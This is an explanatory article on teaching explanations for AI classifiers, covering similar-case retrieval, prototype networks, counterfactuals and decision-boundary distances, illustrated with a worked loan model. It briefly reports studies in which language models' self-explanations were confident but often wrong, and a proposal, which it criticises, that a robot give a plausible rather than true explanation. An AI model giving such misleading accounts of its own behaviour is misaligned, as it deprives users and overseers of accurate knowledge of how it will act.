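# Teaching explanations for AI systems: similar cases, decision boundaries and lessons about classes

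## What is a teaching explanation, and what is it for?

A teaching explanation conveys how an AI system behaves in general, so that the person who receives it (the explainee) can judge what the system will do in cases they have not seen. A justification explanation, by contrast, accounts for a specific decision or group of decisions. Both belong to explainable AI (XAI), a field that goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field's history, researchers soon found that an expert system could tutor novices as well as advise on decisions, and came to separate the "global explanation" of how a system works from "local justification".

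### A loan model

A classifier is a model whose output is a class, meaning one of a set of categories. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the examples of a model that predicts the language of a sentence and one that predicts the species of a tree. Consider a lender whose classifier has two classes, approve and refuse. The model uses two features (properties of the input that it takes into account), the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands. It computes

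score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

and approves if the score is at least 60. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 scores 90 − 45 = 45, so the model refuses.

A learning algorithm picked the weights 2 and −3 because they best separate the borrowers who repaid from those who did not in the training data, which here is records of past loans. A person chose the cut-off of 60, since, as Google points out, training does not set the classification threshold. The lender could raise it to 70 at any time, and what a loan officer had learned about where approvals begin would then be out of date.

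A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output changes from one class to another. For the loan model, it is the straight line 2 × income − 3 × debt = 60. Anyone who knows that line, and which side of it means approval, can predict every decision the model will make. Larger classifiers may have hundreds of features and a boundary that nobody can draw. Neural networks add another difficulty because they turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Two applications with nearly the same embedding will usually get the same decision, even if a loan officer would see little in common between them.

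Generalisation is how a model behaves on inputs outside its training data. The lender cares about this because the old loans are already settled. Generalisation is harder under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Suppose the past borrowers were all salaried employees and the lender now opens a branch for farmers, whose income varies with the harvest. The formula still returns a score for every farmer, but its weights were set without any farmer's repayment record. How much examples can help a person with such cases is a separate problem.

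### Source, depth and scope

The division into justification and teaching comes from Sheh and Monteath's *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, published in the journal *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz* in 2018. The preprint dates from February 2026, but the paper's remarks about what the literature neglects describe the field in 2018. Sridharan and Meadows (2019) report in *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* that Sheh had already listed "teaching" among five categories of explanation in 2017.

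Requirements analysis is the stage of engineering when people write down what a system must do. Sheh and Monteath propose three dimensions for describing explanations, so that the buyers, builders and regulators of AI systems can state at that stage which sort they need and then check whether a given technique can supply it.

An explanation's source is where its information comes from. An introspective explanation draws on the same process that produced the decision. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from outside that process, for example from a second system that observes only inputs and outputs. There is a continuum between the two. Someone who reads the weights off the loan model can explain it introspectively. A consultant who has only a file of past decisions might conclude that the lender refuses anyone with a debt above 12. That rule could fit every case in the file and still be wrong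 about an applicant with an income of 80 and a debt of 15, whom the lender would accept with a score of 115.

Explanations differ in depth. Attribute explanations describe how the model uses the features, while model explanations also cover how the model arose from its training data and background knowledge. Some attribute explanations only identify the attributes, such as "income and debt both counted", while others describe their use, such as "each thousand of debt cancels one and a half thousand of income". Sheh and Monteath show the value of model explanations with the example of an image classifier on an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image led to the error and what in the training produced it, because the cause in training may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.

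Scope is the dimension that defines teaching. What matters is the intent behind an explanation. If the aim is to account for one decision, or for a particular group of decisions, Sheh and Monteath class it as justification, and they class everything else as teaching. (In a later passage on forensic uses, the names Depth and Scope have changed places, apparently by mistake.)

Some of these terms have different meanings elsewhere. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what the social sciences know about explanation, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. For Sheh and Monteath, a justification explanation may be entirely about how the system reached its decision, provided the intent is to explain that decision. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) introduced the TED method (Teaching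 Explanations for Decisions), in which the explanations teach the model. People attach a reason such as "insufficient salary" to each decision in the training data, and the model learns to output a reason along with its decision. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents the method as an alternative to exposing how a model works inside.

### The questions a teaching explanation answers

Sheh and Monteath describe a range of questions that call for teaching. They run from questions whose answers are mostly about individual instances, either past cases or synthetic ones that the model generates, through questions about the decision boundary, to abstract questions about whole classes. The loan model is simple enough for all of them to be answered.

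| Question | Answer from the loan model |
|---|---|
| Which other cases do you consider similar to this one? | Income 44 with debt 14, and income 47 with debt 16. Both score 46, and the model refuses both. |
| How far must this attribute move to change the decision? | Income must rise by 7.5, to 52.5. Alternatively, debt must fall by 5, to 10. |
| Which attributes were significant in deciding on this class? | Income and debt. One unit of debt weighs as much as 1.5 units of income. |
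| What are the differences between these classes? | Approved applicants have an income of at least 30 plus one and a half times their debt. |

Answers further down the table are more useful and harder to produce. Only the last one lets a loan officer predict every decision, and it is short only because the boundary is a straight line. Sheh and Monteath note that for a model with a complicated boundary, even the question about moving one attribute may have a very complex answer.

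Sheh and Monteath argue that teaching explanations are important for forming trust in an AI system, particularly trust that it will generalise properly beyond the examples people have seen. This is plausible, because a loan officer who knows only why the model refused one applicant has little basis for trusting it with the next. But the paper contains no experiment, so the claim is a hypothesis that user studies would have to confirm.

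Their own account of Source also limits the claim. A post-hoc rationalisation may differ from the model anywhere, and in general the only way to find out where is to test the model on more inputs. A teaching explanation from such a source could therefore be least reliable on the unfamiliar cases it is meant to cover. The claim is also in some tension with their advice on service robots. They suggest that an explanation the user will accept may be preferable to a true one, as long as it is plausible wherever the user is likely to observe the robot. Such an explanation may be adequate as a justification, but it would be poor teaching because the explainee would apply a false rule to new situations. Good teaching should also sometimes reduce trust. For example, an officer who learns that the loan model does not use savings has reason to rely on it less for a retired applicant.

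### Intent, and a more practical test

The definition of Scope depends on intent, which makes it hard to apply to an existing explanation. Suppose a screen shows the refused applicant's details next to three past applications with similar figures, all of which the model refused. The screen is a justification if a loan officer shows it to the applicant to make the point that others in the same position got the same answer, but it is teaching if a trainer shows the same screen to a new officer who is learning how the model works. The "group of decisions" in the definition is also a problem because it has no size limit, and an account of every refusal the model has ever made is close to an account of the model.

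There is still a reasonable case for defining a teaching explanation by its intent. Sheh and Monteath wrote for people who specify a system before it exists, when they can say little about an explanation except its purpose. Work on expert systems also supports the view that what an explanation does depends on more than its text. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes how researchers in the 1980s stopped thinking that a program could explain itself by replaying its reasoning steps, and began to treat explanation as an interaction that depends on the user's goals and background.

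Other classifications sort explanations by the question they answer rather than by intent. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) pairs similar training examples with "what-else" questions, pictures of the decision boundary with "how" questions, and hypothetical changes that would produce a different output with "how-to" questions. This approach is easier to apply, but it does not show whether the explainee has learned something general.

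A more practical test is whether the explanation helps with cases it did not show. The screen with three refusals gives the new officer no reason to expect that the model will approve an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 15, whose score is 75. Suppose the screen also showed two approved applications, one with an income of 53 and a debt of 15, the other with an income of 45 and a debt of 10. The officer could then see that either more income or less debt can turn a refusal into an approval, and could predict the new case correctly. Machine teaching, the study of how to lead a learner to a concept with the least data or effort, deals with which examples to add. The teaching succeeds if the officer's prediction matches the model's output, whether or not that output is right, so a well-taught officer also expects the refusal when the model wrongly turns down a good borrower.

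Researchers who study language models have arrived at much the same test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. A panel of five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

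(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for instance, the explanation has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the measure is one third. Across the 18 models, the measure ranged from 11% to about 37%. These explanations were intended as justifications, since each explained a single answer, but they also taught something by the practical test. The two ways of distinguishing justifications from teaching explanations can therefore give different results.

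The test can also detect harmful explanations. In the same experiment, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favourable result for explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help the five models that tried to predict the Qwen models' behaviour. After the Qwen models were trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The two papers use different settings and tasks, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference in results comes from the explanations themselves.

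In both results the explainee is a language model, and a person may learn more or less from the same text. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the test to human users as well as to models. The choice of new cases matters too. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features of each question because, they argue, a more distant case tests what the observer knows about the model's other beliefs instead of testing the explanation. A claim that an explanation "helps with new cases" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much those cases differ from the one explained.

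### Accurate rules that teach nothing

A model can be fully open to inspection and still fail this test. Sheh and Monteath's example is a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of if-then questions and which many people regard as explainable by nature. In an ordinary tree, each question compares one feature with one number. Suppose the inputs are points in a square, and the class depends on whether y is greater than x. The concept takes a few words to state, and its boundary is the diagonal y = x. But the tree can only compare x or y with a fixed number, not with each other, so every piece of its boundary runs parallel to a side of the square. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, describe the result as a staircase that approximates the slanted line.

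Suppose points are spread evenly across a square with sides of length 1, and the diagonal separates two classes. A decision tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by dividing the square into n vertical strips and setting one threshold on y in each, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The staircase misclassifies a share of 1/(4n) of the points. With 25 strips, the tree is right 99% of the time, but it has 50 rules, and none of them compares x with y. The loan model's boundary is also a slanted line, so a tree that imitated it would contain rules such as "if debt is between 14 and 16 and income is at least 52.5, approve". An officer could memorise dozens of these without noticing that debt trades off against income at a fixed rate.

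Sheh and Monteath consider such a set of rules no more informative to a human than the weights of a neural network. They conclude that the tree supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations on these attributes. This seems right about the list of rules but too sweeping about the tree. With only two features, anyone can plot the staircase and see the diagonal, or show a learner points from both sides and let them find the pattern. A person who learns "y greater than x" this way will predict the 25-strip tree's output correctly 99% of the time. With twenty features, such a plot is impossible and the objection is stronger.

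A tree whose questions may combine several features needs only one question for the diagonal. These trees are less common partly because they take a lot of computation to build. By Murthy and colleagues' formulas, 1,000 past loans with two features can be split in 2,000 distinct ways on a single feature and in up to about two million ways on a combination of the two. The second number grows very quickly as features are added. The trade-off persists in recent work. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), splits on one feature are easy to interpret but may require deeper trees to capture complex relationships between features.

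Builders of expert systems met a related problem decades earlier. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating infections, performed well, and its developers assumed that its rules would make good teaching material. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that when a second program, GUIDON, used those rules to teach medical students, the explanations accomplished surprisingly little because the system did not contain the reasons for the rules. For example, one rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight but does not include the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. GUIDON taught medicine rather than the behaviour of MYCIN, so the parallel is not exact, but the same test would reveal the failure. A student who has only the rule can apply it to any seven-year-old but has no basis for answering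 a question about a different drug.

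## How does a system find similar cases, and similar in what sense?

A similar case is a real or synthetic input that is close to the new case under a stated measure of distance. The standard way to find one is nearest-neighbour retrieval. The system turns the new case into a list of numbers, which may be its raw features or its embedding, and computes the distance from that list to the list for every stored case, usually from the training data. It then shows the closest few cases, each with its recorded label and the model's output.

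A display should include both the label and the output because they can differ. In the lender's file, the label is whether the borrower repaid, while the output is approve or refuse. Labels can also help explain an error. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, describe a network that read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The training images nearest to that 6 were labelled 0 but looked like 6s, which makes the mistake understandable.

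Where training data is sparse, even the nearest stored cases may be too distant to be relevant, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) warn in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain with real examples. The farmers at the lender's new branch have this problem, because the only past borrowers on file are salaried employees.

### The choice of distance

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance on raw features. For two cases x and x′, with i standing for each feature in turn, it is

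raw distance = √ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Nothing in this formula depends on the model, so two lenders with opposite policies would retrieve the same cases from the same file. One way to bring the model in is to multiply each difference by the weight wᵢ that the model gives to that feature:

weighted distance = √ Σ (wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ))²

Another is to compare embeddings. If h(x) is the list of numbers in a network's last layer before the output, then

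embedding distance = √ Σ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(x′))²

Some systems use cosine similarity instead, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

The refused applicant in the loan example has an income of 45 and a debt of 15. Suppose two other cases are on file. Case A has an income of 45 and a debt of 21, and the model refuses it with a score of 27. Case B has an income of 53 and a debt of 15, and the model approves it with a score of 61.

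| Measure | Distance to A (refused) | Distance to B (approved) | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 6 | 8 | A |
| Features weighted 2 and 3 | 18 | 16 | B |

An applicant who sees A learns that someone with the same income and more debt was also rejected. This teaches the applicant little, since more debt could only hurt an application. An applicant who sees B learns that an extra 8 thousand of income is enough for approval. Both displays are accurate, but the applicant can't tell that the choice of formula determined which one appeared.

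However, case B would be an odd justification for a refusal, because that applicant was approved. Some systems therefore search only among cases of one class, here the refusals, which would return case A.

Raw distance also depends on units. If the file recorded debts in hundreds and incomes in thousands, A would be 60 away instead of 6, so B would be nearest.

The loan model has no hidden layers, but its score can serve as a one-number embedding. On that measure the distances are again 18 and 16. But an applicant with an income of 75 and a debt of 35 also scores 45, so their distance from the refused applicant is zero. The measure is faithful to the model, but a person who sees only the two files would struggle to learn anything from the pairing.

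### Twin systems

The weight a neural network gives to each feature can't be read directly from the network. A twin system estimates these weights and passes them to a nearest-neighbour model that runs alongside the network on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the nearest-neighbour model finds the cases that explain it. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a farmer who asks why a model predicts 23 tons of grass next week. The farmer is told that next week resembles week 12 of two years ago in weather and fertiliser use, when the yield was 22.5 tons.

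*How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a group at the Korean Advanced Institute of Science and Technology was pairing neural networks with case retrieval around 1999. Much of that work used global weights, meaning one set of feature weights for all cases. Local weights vary from case to case, which suits a neural network better because a feature may matter a great deal in one region of the input space and not at all in another.

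*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) introduced a local method called COLE, which compares cases by how much each feature contributes to the output. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. The refused applicant's contributions are 90 from income and −45 from debt, case A's are 90 and −63, and case B's are 106 and −45. Case A is therefore 18 away from the applicant and case B is 16 away, the same distances as with weighted features. In a network, COLE estimates the contributions with techniques such as DeepLIFT, which works backwards from the output through the layers and divides the credit among the inputs. It then searches for the nearest neighbours using the contributions instead of the features.

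To test the method, Kenny and Keane measured how often the neighbour model predicted the same class as the network. Across seven tabular datasets, average agreement was 91% with no weights, 94% to 95% with global weights, and 99% with DeepLIFT contributions. In five tests on image classifiers, average agreement was 85% when the search used the network's internal activations and 99.6% when it used contributions. Computing the contributions for 60,000 images took under two hours on a laptop, and each search then took a fraction of a second.

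These figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network misclassified, to get a clean comparison. Agreement was lower with those cases left in, although the ranking of the methods barely changed. The test is also partly circular in problems with several classes, because COLE computes contributions towards the class the network has predicted, so the list of numbers for a new case already contains information about that prediction. Two models can also agree on every output for different reasons, so high agreement does not establish that the retrieved cases are the ones that matter for the network's predictions. Only a handful of user studies have examined whether twin systems help people.

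### Influential examples

An influential example is a training case whose removal would change the model's behaviour on the case in question, even if the two cases don't look similar. For instance, a past borrower who defaulted despite a very high income may have lowered the weight on income during training, and so affected every later applicant, including those with nothing in common with that borrower.

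The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without the example, which is too expensive to do for every case. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients. The gradient g(z) of a case z describes how the model's error on that case would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. The estimate is

influence = g(new case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(training case)

where H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves around the current parameters. Poché and colleagues point out two differences from a search for neighbours. Training cases that the model fits badly get more influence, so outliers can dominate, and H⁻¹ takes account of how far the rest of the data would resist the removal. The survey also reports a dispute over the accuracy of these estimates in deep networks. The mathematics assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that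 the model is near it, and neither holds for such networks in general.

Influential examples serve a different purpose in teaching than similar cases do. A developer can use influential examples to decide which records to check or remove. They are less useful to a loan officer who wants to predict the model's next decision, since the officer cannot tell from an influential loan which new applicants the model will treat similarly.

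### Do the retrieved cases reflect the model?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 similarity measures on six datasets of images, text and tables. They used three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements. The first is whether a measure depends on the model. They ranked the training cases by similarity using a trained model, then again using a model with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure does not reflect what the model has learned. The second test is whether the most similar training case belongs to the class that the model predicted. The third is whether it belongs to the same subclass as the case being explained. For this test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model to separate those, and checked whether, for example, the nearest neighbour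 of a cat was still a cat.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features, straight-line distance | No | 62% | 64% |
| Last-layer embedding, cosine | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| All layers, cosine | Not on every dataset | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Gradients, cosine | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Influence functions score low because a few training cases have very large gradients, and the formula keeps picking these whatever the new case is. This is fine if the aim is to find influential examples, but they are poor substitutes for similar ones. Cosine similarity does much better on gradients because it removes the effect of their size.

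Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, which did best of the 14 measures on these tests. However, its near-perfect score for class is less impressive than it looks. They show that for a linear model the measure equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. With only two classes, the second cosine is +1 when the classes match and −1 when they do not, so the measure almost always picks a case of the same class. If past decisions served as the labels, it would rule out case B for the loan applicant and return A.

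For subclasses, the last-layer embedding did no better than raw features, perhaps because the last layer mostly keeps what separates the classes and discards differences within them. A search on that layer may be faithful to the model's decision but still return a case from the wrong subclass, such as a frog to explain why a cat was classified as an animal.

A similarity measure can also easily pass all three tests for the wrong reasons. Requiring it to depend on the model rules out only the worst measures, and matching classes make an explanation plausible but not necessarily true. None of the tests checks whether a person who sees the retrieved case can predict the model's next output.

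### Prototype networks

A prototype network makes similarity part of the classifier, so it doesn't need a separate neighbour model. The original is ProtoPNet, a 2019 image classifier that explains its outputs in the form "this looks like that". *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on ProtoPNet and its successors. ProtoPNet converts an image into a grid of embeddings, one for each region. Each prototype is also an embedding, and training ties it to a patch of a real training image, such as the beak of a particular bird. The network compares every region with every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities, using learned weights.

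An explanation based on similarities to prototypes can be incomplete even when the model computes its output from those same similarities. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two species of penguin and five prototypes. One image matches a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8, an emperor penguin's neck patch with 3, and the other prototypes with 2 or less. The weighted scores are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor. A display that shows only the best match would explain this result by the royal beak. A second image also matches the beak with 8, but it matches two emperor prototypes with 6 and 7. It scores 115 for royal and 137 for emperor, so the display would give the same explanation for the opposite class.

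To fix this, they keep adding prototypes to the explanation until any image that fits it is certain to get the same class. Two are enough in the penguin example, because if the beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, royal wins by at least 14 points. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extend the method to networks with other measures of similarity, and note that the number of prototypes needed is not known in advance. This kind of guarantee is close to ideal for teaching because it covers every image that meets the condition, but a person cannot tell by looking whether a new image would score 3 or 7 on the neck patch.

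Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that a network's measure of similarity may not match a person's. They trained ProtoPNets on photographs of birds and then added noise too faint to see. The networks still classified the birds correctly, but one matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given to the real head. In another experiment, they compressed the training images of half the species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. Compressed test images of those species matched their prototypes much better than the uncompressed originals did, even though the two versions look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use traces of compression, but its explanations didn't show this.

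The noise was deliberate, and such images may be rare in practice. The compression result is more troubling because images often differ in file format, lighting or equipment. A person who studied the prototypes would expect the network to recognise beaks and wings, so they would be surprised when it did worse on a sharper photograph.

Later designs do not clearly match human judgments of similarity any better. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of prototypes and matching image patches, and all but one of the newer methods did worse than ProtoPNet on visible similarity. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case in which a network gave similarities of 0.96 and above to patches that may look quite different to a person. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that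 part-prototypes exist only as embeddings, so nobody can check directly what they mean. The patch on the screen illustrates the prototype, and the person must guess which of the patch's properties count.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes can also summarise a dataset without being part of any classifier. MMD-critic, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2016, selects a small set of typical cases and a further set of "criticisms", which are cases that the typical ones represent badly. It takes its name from the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far two collections of cases differ. Given a formula for the similarity of any two cases, the squared discrepancy is

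(average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

The method adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the case that reduces this quantity most. The last term makes the method less likely to pick near-duplicates. To find criticisms, it compares each case's average similarity to the data with its average similarity to the prototypes, and looks for cases where the two differ most. In the lender's file, the prototypes might be a few ordinary salaried borrowers, and a criticism might be a retiree living on savings.

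Such a summary describes the data. If similarity is computed from raw features, the prototypes don't depend on the model at all. Poché and colleagues mention two ways to make the summary informative about a model. One is to run the model on the prototypes and criticisms and look for weaknesses, and the other is to select the prototypes in the model's embedding space. Running the model on criticisms seems especially useful for teaching, because a learner who has seen only typical cases will tend to overestimate how regular the model's behavior is.

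### Synthetic neighbours

When the file contains no close neighbour, a system can make one. With two features this is easy, since anyone can type an income of 44 and a debt of 14 into the loan model. Images require a generative model. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, use a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds an image from such a list. They compress the image in question, change the numbers in small steps, and rebuild an image at each step. The classifier then labels these images, and a person looks through the results. In one example, the rebuilt images around a misclassified digit shade from 4 into 9, and some of them fall on the other side of the decision boundary.

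The labels in such a display come from the classifier itself, but the autoencoder determines which images are available to label. For handwritten digits, Zeng and colleagues represented each image with only ten numbers, so the neighbourhood can vary in at most ten ways. If the classifier responds to something that the autoencoder smooths away, such as the traces of compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, no synthetic neighbour will reveal it. The display can also make an effect of the autoencoder look like a property of the classifier. Zeng and colleagues observed that images near the boundary often have ambiguous shapes. This may be a fact about the classifier, but an autoencoder that blends a 4 into a 9 will produce ambiguous shapes in the middle whichever classifier is used.

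Poché and colleagues leave generated examples out of their survey partly for this reason. Generators often fail to produce realistic images, and using them means explaining one model with another. The survey reports no experiment that separates the generator's tendencies from the classifier's, so the size of the problem is unclear. An easy partial check is to compress and rebuild the original image without changing any of the numbers, then see whether the classifier's output stays the same. If the output changes, the neighbourhood is unreliable from the start.

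Some systems add a third model. *Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) describes POEM, which uses a decision tree to imitate the classifier near a given image and generates examples that satisfy the tree's rules. The tree does not always match the classifier, so POEM uses a tree only if it is consistent with the new image. This check is a weaker safeguard for the examples around the image than for the image itself.

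### Objections and replies

Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, argues that designers should avoid explaining with similar training cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Dodge calls such explanations unsound for any other model because they imply a way of deciding that the model does not use. Dodge also argues that people dislike these explanations, that distance is a poor guide to meaning, that a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that the method needs training data, which may be private or unavailable.

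One reply on soundness is to make the model fit the explanation. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) take the embedding from a deep network and use a nearest-neighbour classifier to make the prediction from it, so the cases shown are the real basis of the output. They report that a few training examples can account for each prediction, with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. The other reply is that users can at least measure how often a twin system's explanation departs from its network. The first reply is stronger, but it does not make the embedding any easier to understand. Even for true nearest-neighbour models, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that neighbours with very many features may be too complex for a person to interpret.

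Dodge identifies two problems with distance. First, the same distance can mean different things in different places. Lowering the refused applicant's debt by 5 brings approval, but the same reduction changes nothing for someone with the same debt and an income of 20. Dodge is right about this, and no choice of weights fixes it, although showing the model's output beside each neighbour helps. Second, features are missing from the data. In Dodge's example, a car insurer compares drivers on age and mileage but has no data on their drinking. This is a good objection to the claim that a decision was right, but a weaker one to teaching, because the aim there is to predict the model, which doesn't use information about drinking either.

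As an example of weak evidence, Dodge cites an earlier study of a model that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision it was meant to support. Dodge treats this as self-refutation, but the labels recorded what happened to those people, not what the model predicted for them. A model that gives the same output for the same input would have treated them all alike. For teaching, the contradiction is useful because it shows the explainee that the model departs from the record for people with these features. It becomes a failure only when the display omits the model's outputs or offers the cases as proof that the decision was correct.

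Showing similar cases can expose private data, and this problem has no general solution. Synthetic neighbours avoid showing a real customer's file, but the generator introduces distortions.

Hüllermeier (2020) notes in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* that people may not accept an explanation even when it is sound. A good measure of similarity may have to give features different weights and let them interact, but people are unlikely to accept a similar case if they cannot see why it is similar. They may also be unable to judge how similar two cases are, since a distance of 16 means nothing without something to compare it with.

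Hüllermeier suggests explaining decisions with analogies, which use three known cases instead of one. Suppose the model approved an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and refused one with an income of 52 and the same debt. Case B, whom the model approved, differs in the same way from the refused applicant who wants an explanation, with 8 thousand more income and the same debt. The analogy shows that applicant which difference matters and how large it is, without a distance formula. The three cases need not be close to the applicant, and a dataset contains far more triplets than single cases, so a good analogy is easier to find than a close neighbour. Hüllermeier illustrated the idea on rankings of 172 mathematics journals, but described the evidence as anecdotal and called for a user study. An analogy can mislead, since 8 thousand more income would not help someone with an income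 of 30 and a debt of 15.

Other replies aim to show what makes the images similar. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) presents each prototype as several image patches instead of one, so that people can look for what the patches share. Poché and colleagues describe a method that changes the colour or shape of an image and records how much the similarity score changes. This can show, for example, that shape mattered and colour did not. Both are improvements, but viewers still have to guess what a set of patches has in common, and the second method can only test properties that someone thought to vary.

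Printing the loan model's two weights would show the applicant why B is closer than A. But the applicant would then also know most of the rule and have little need of either case. Similar cases are most useful when nobody can state the rule briefly, which is also when it is hardest to show a person why the cases are similar.

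## How is the distance to a decision boundary found and shown?

Case B, the approved applicant with an income of 53 and a debt of 15, shows the refused applicant that 8 thousand more income would have been enough. An increase of 7.5 thousand would also have been enough, but nobody on file has an income of 52.5. Explaining the decision boundary means finding the point where the model's output changes, whether or not a real case lies there.

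### The linear case

For a model that decides by a weighted sum, the distance has an exact formula. Let w be the list of weights and b the cut-off with its sign reversed, so that the boundary is where w·x + b = 0. The straight-line distance from a case x to the boundary is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The top of the fraction is the gap between the score and the cut-off. The bottom is the length of the weight vector, which is how much the score changes per unit of movement in the direction that changes it fastest. For the loan model, w is (2, −3) and b is −60. The refused applicant's score of 45 is 15 below the cut-off, and ‖w‖ is √(2² + 3²) = √13, so the distance is 15/√13, or about 4.16. The nearest approved point has an income of about 47.3 and a debt of about 11.5.

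That point is a counterfactual, a changed version of the case that receives a different decision. Two others are an income of 52.5 with the same debt and a debt of 10 with the same income. Both are more than 4.16 away, but they are easier to explain because only one number changes. A semi-factual is a changed version that receives the same decision: "Even if your income were 52, the model would refuse you." The score would then be 59.

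The semi-factual at 52 and the counterfactual at 52.5 locate the boundary to within half a thousand, but only for applicants with a debt of 15. A loan officer who also learns that the boundary is at an income of 45 when the debt is 10 can work out the slope and therefore the whole rule.

The figure of 4.16 is less useful to either of them because it combines income and debt. It also depends on how one measures distance.

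| Measure | Distance to the boundary | Nearest approved case |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.16 | Income 47.3, debt 11.5 |
| Sum of the changes | 5 | Income 45, debt 10 |
| Largest single change | 3 | Income 48, debt 12 |
| Straight line, with debt recorded in hundreds | 7.42 | Income 52.3, debt 14.9 |

As with similar cases, the result depends on the units. Recording debt in hundreds changes the advice from mostly about debt to almost entirely about income.

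### Estimates for curved boundaries

In a deep network, computing the exact distance is intractable, according to *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018). The usual substitute treats the boundary as straight in the neighbourhood of the case. If f(x) is the amount by which the score for one class exceeds the score for the other, and ∇f(x) is its gradient (the rate at which f changes with each feature), then

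estimated distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives versions of this estimate for other measures of distance, including those in the second and third rows of the table. The estimate is exact for a linear model, because the gradient is w everywhere, but it can be far from the true distance on a curved function. Suppose a model approves anyone whose savings have a square root of at least 10, and an applicant has savings of 49. The boundary is at 100, so the true distance is 51. At 49 the square root is 3 short and rises by 1/14 per unit, so the estimate is 42. That step leads to 91, and a second step from there reaches about 99.8. DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes that flip a classifier's output, repeats such steps until the class changes. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) compares this approach with the single-step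 estimate.

There is some evidence that a single step is often adequate. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a check on 200 test points. The network's output usually reached zero close to where the estimate predicted, and did so more reliably in larger networks. However, the network disagreed with a closely related function on these points, so they probably already lay near the boundary, where a straight-line estimate is most likely to be accurate.

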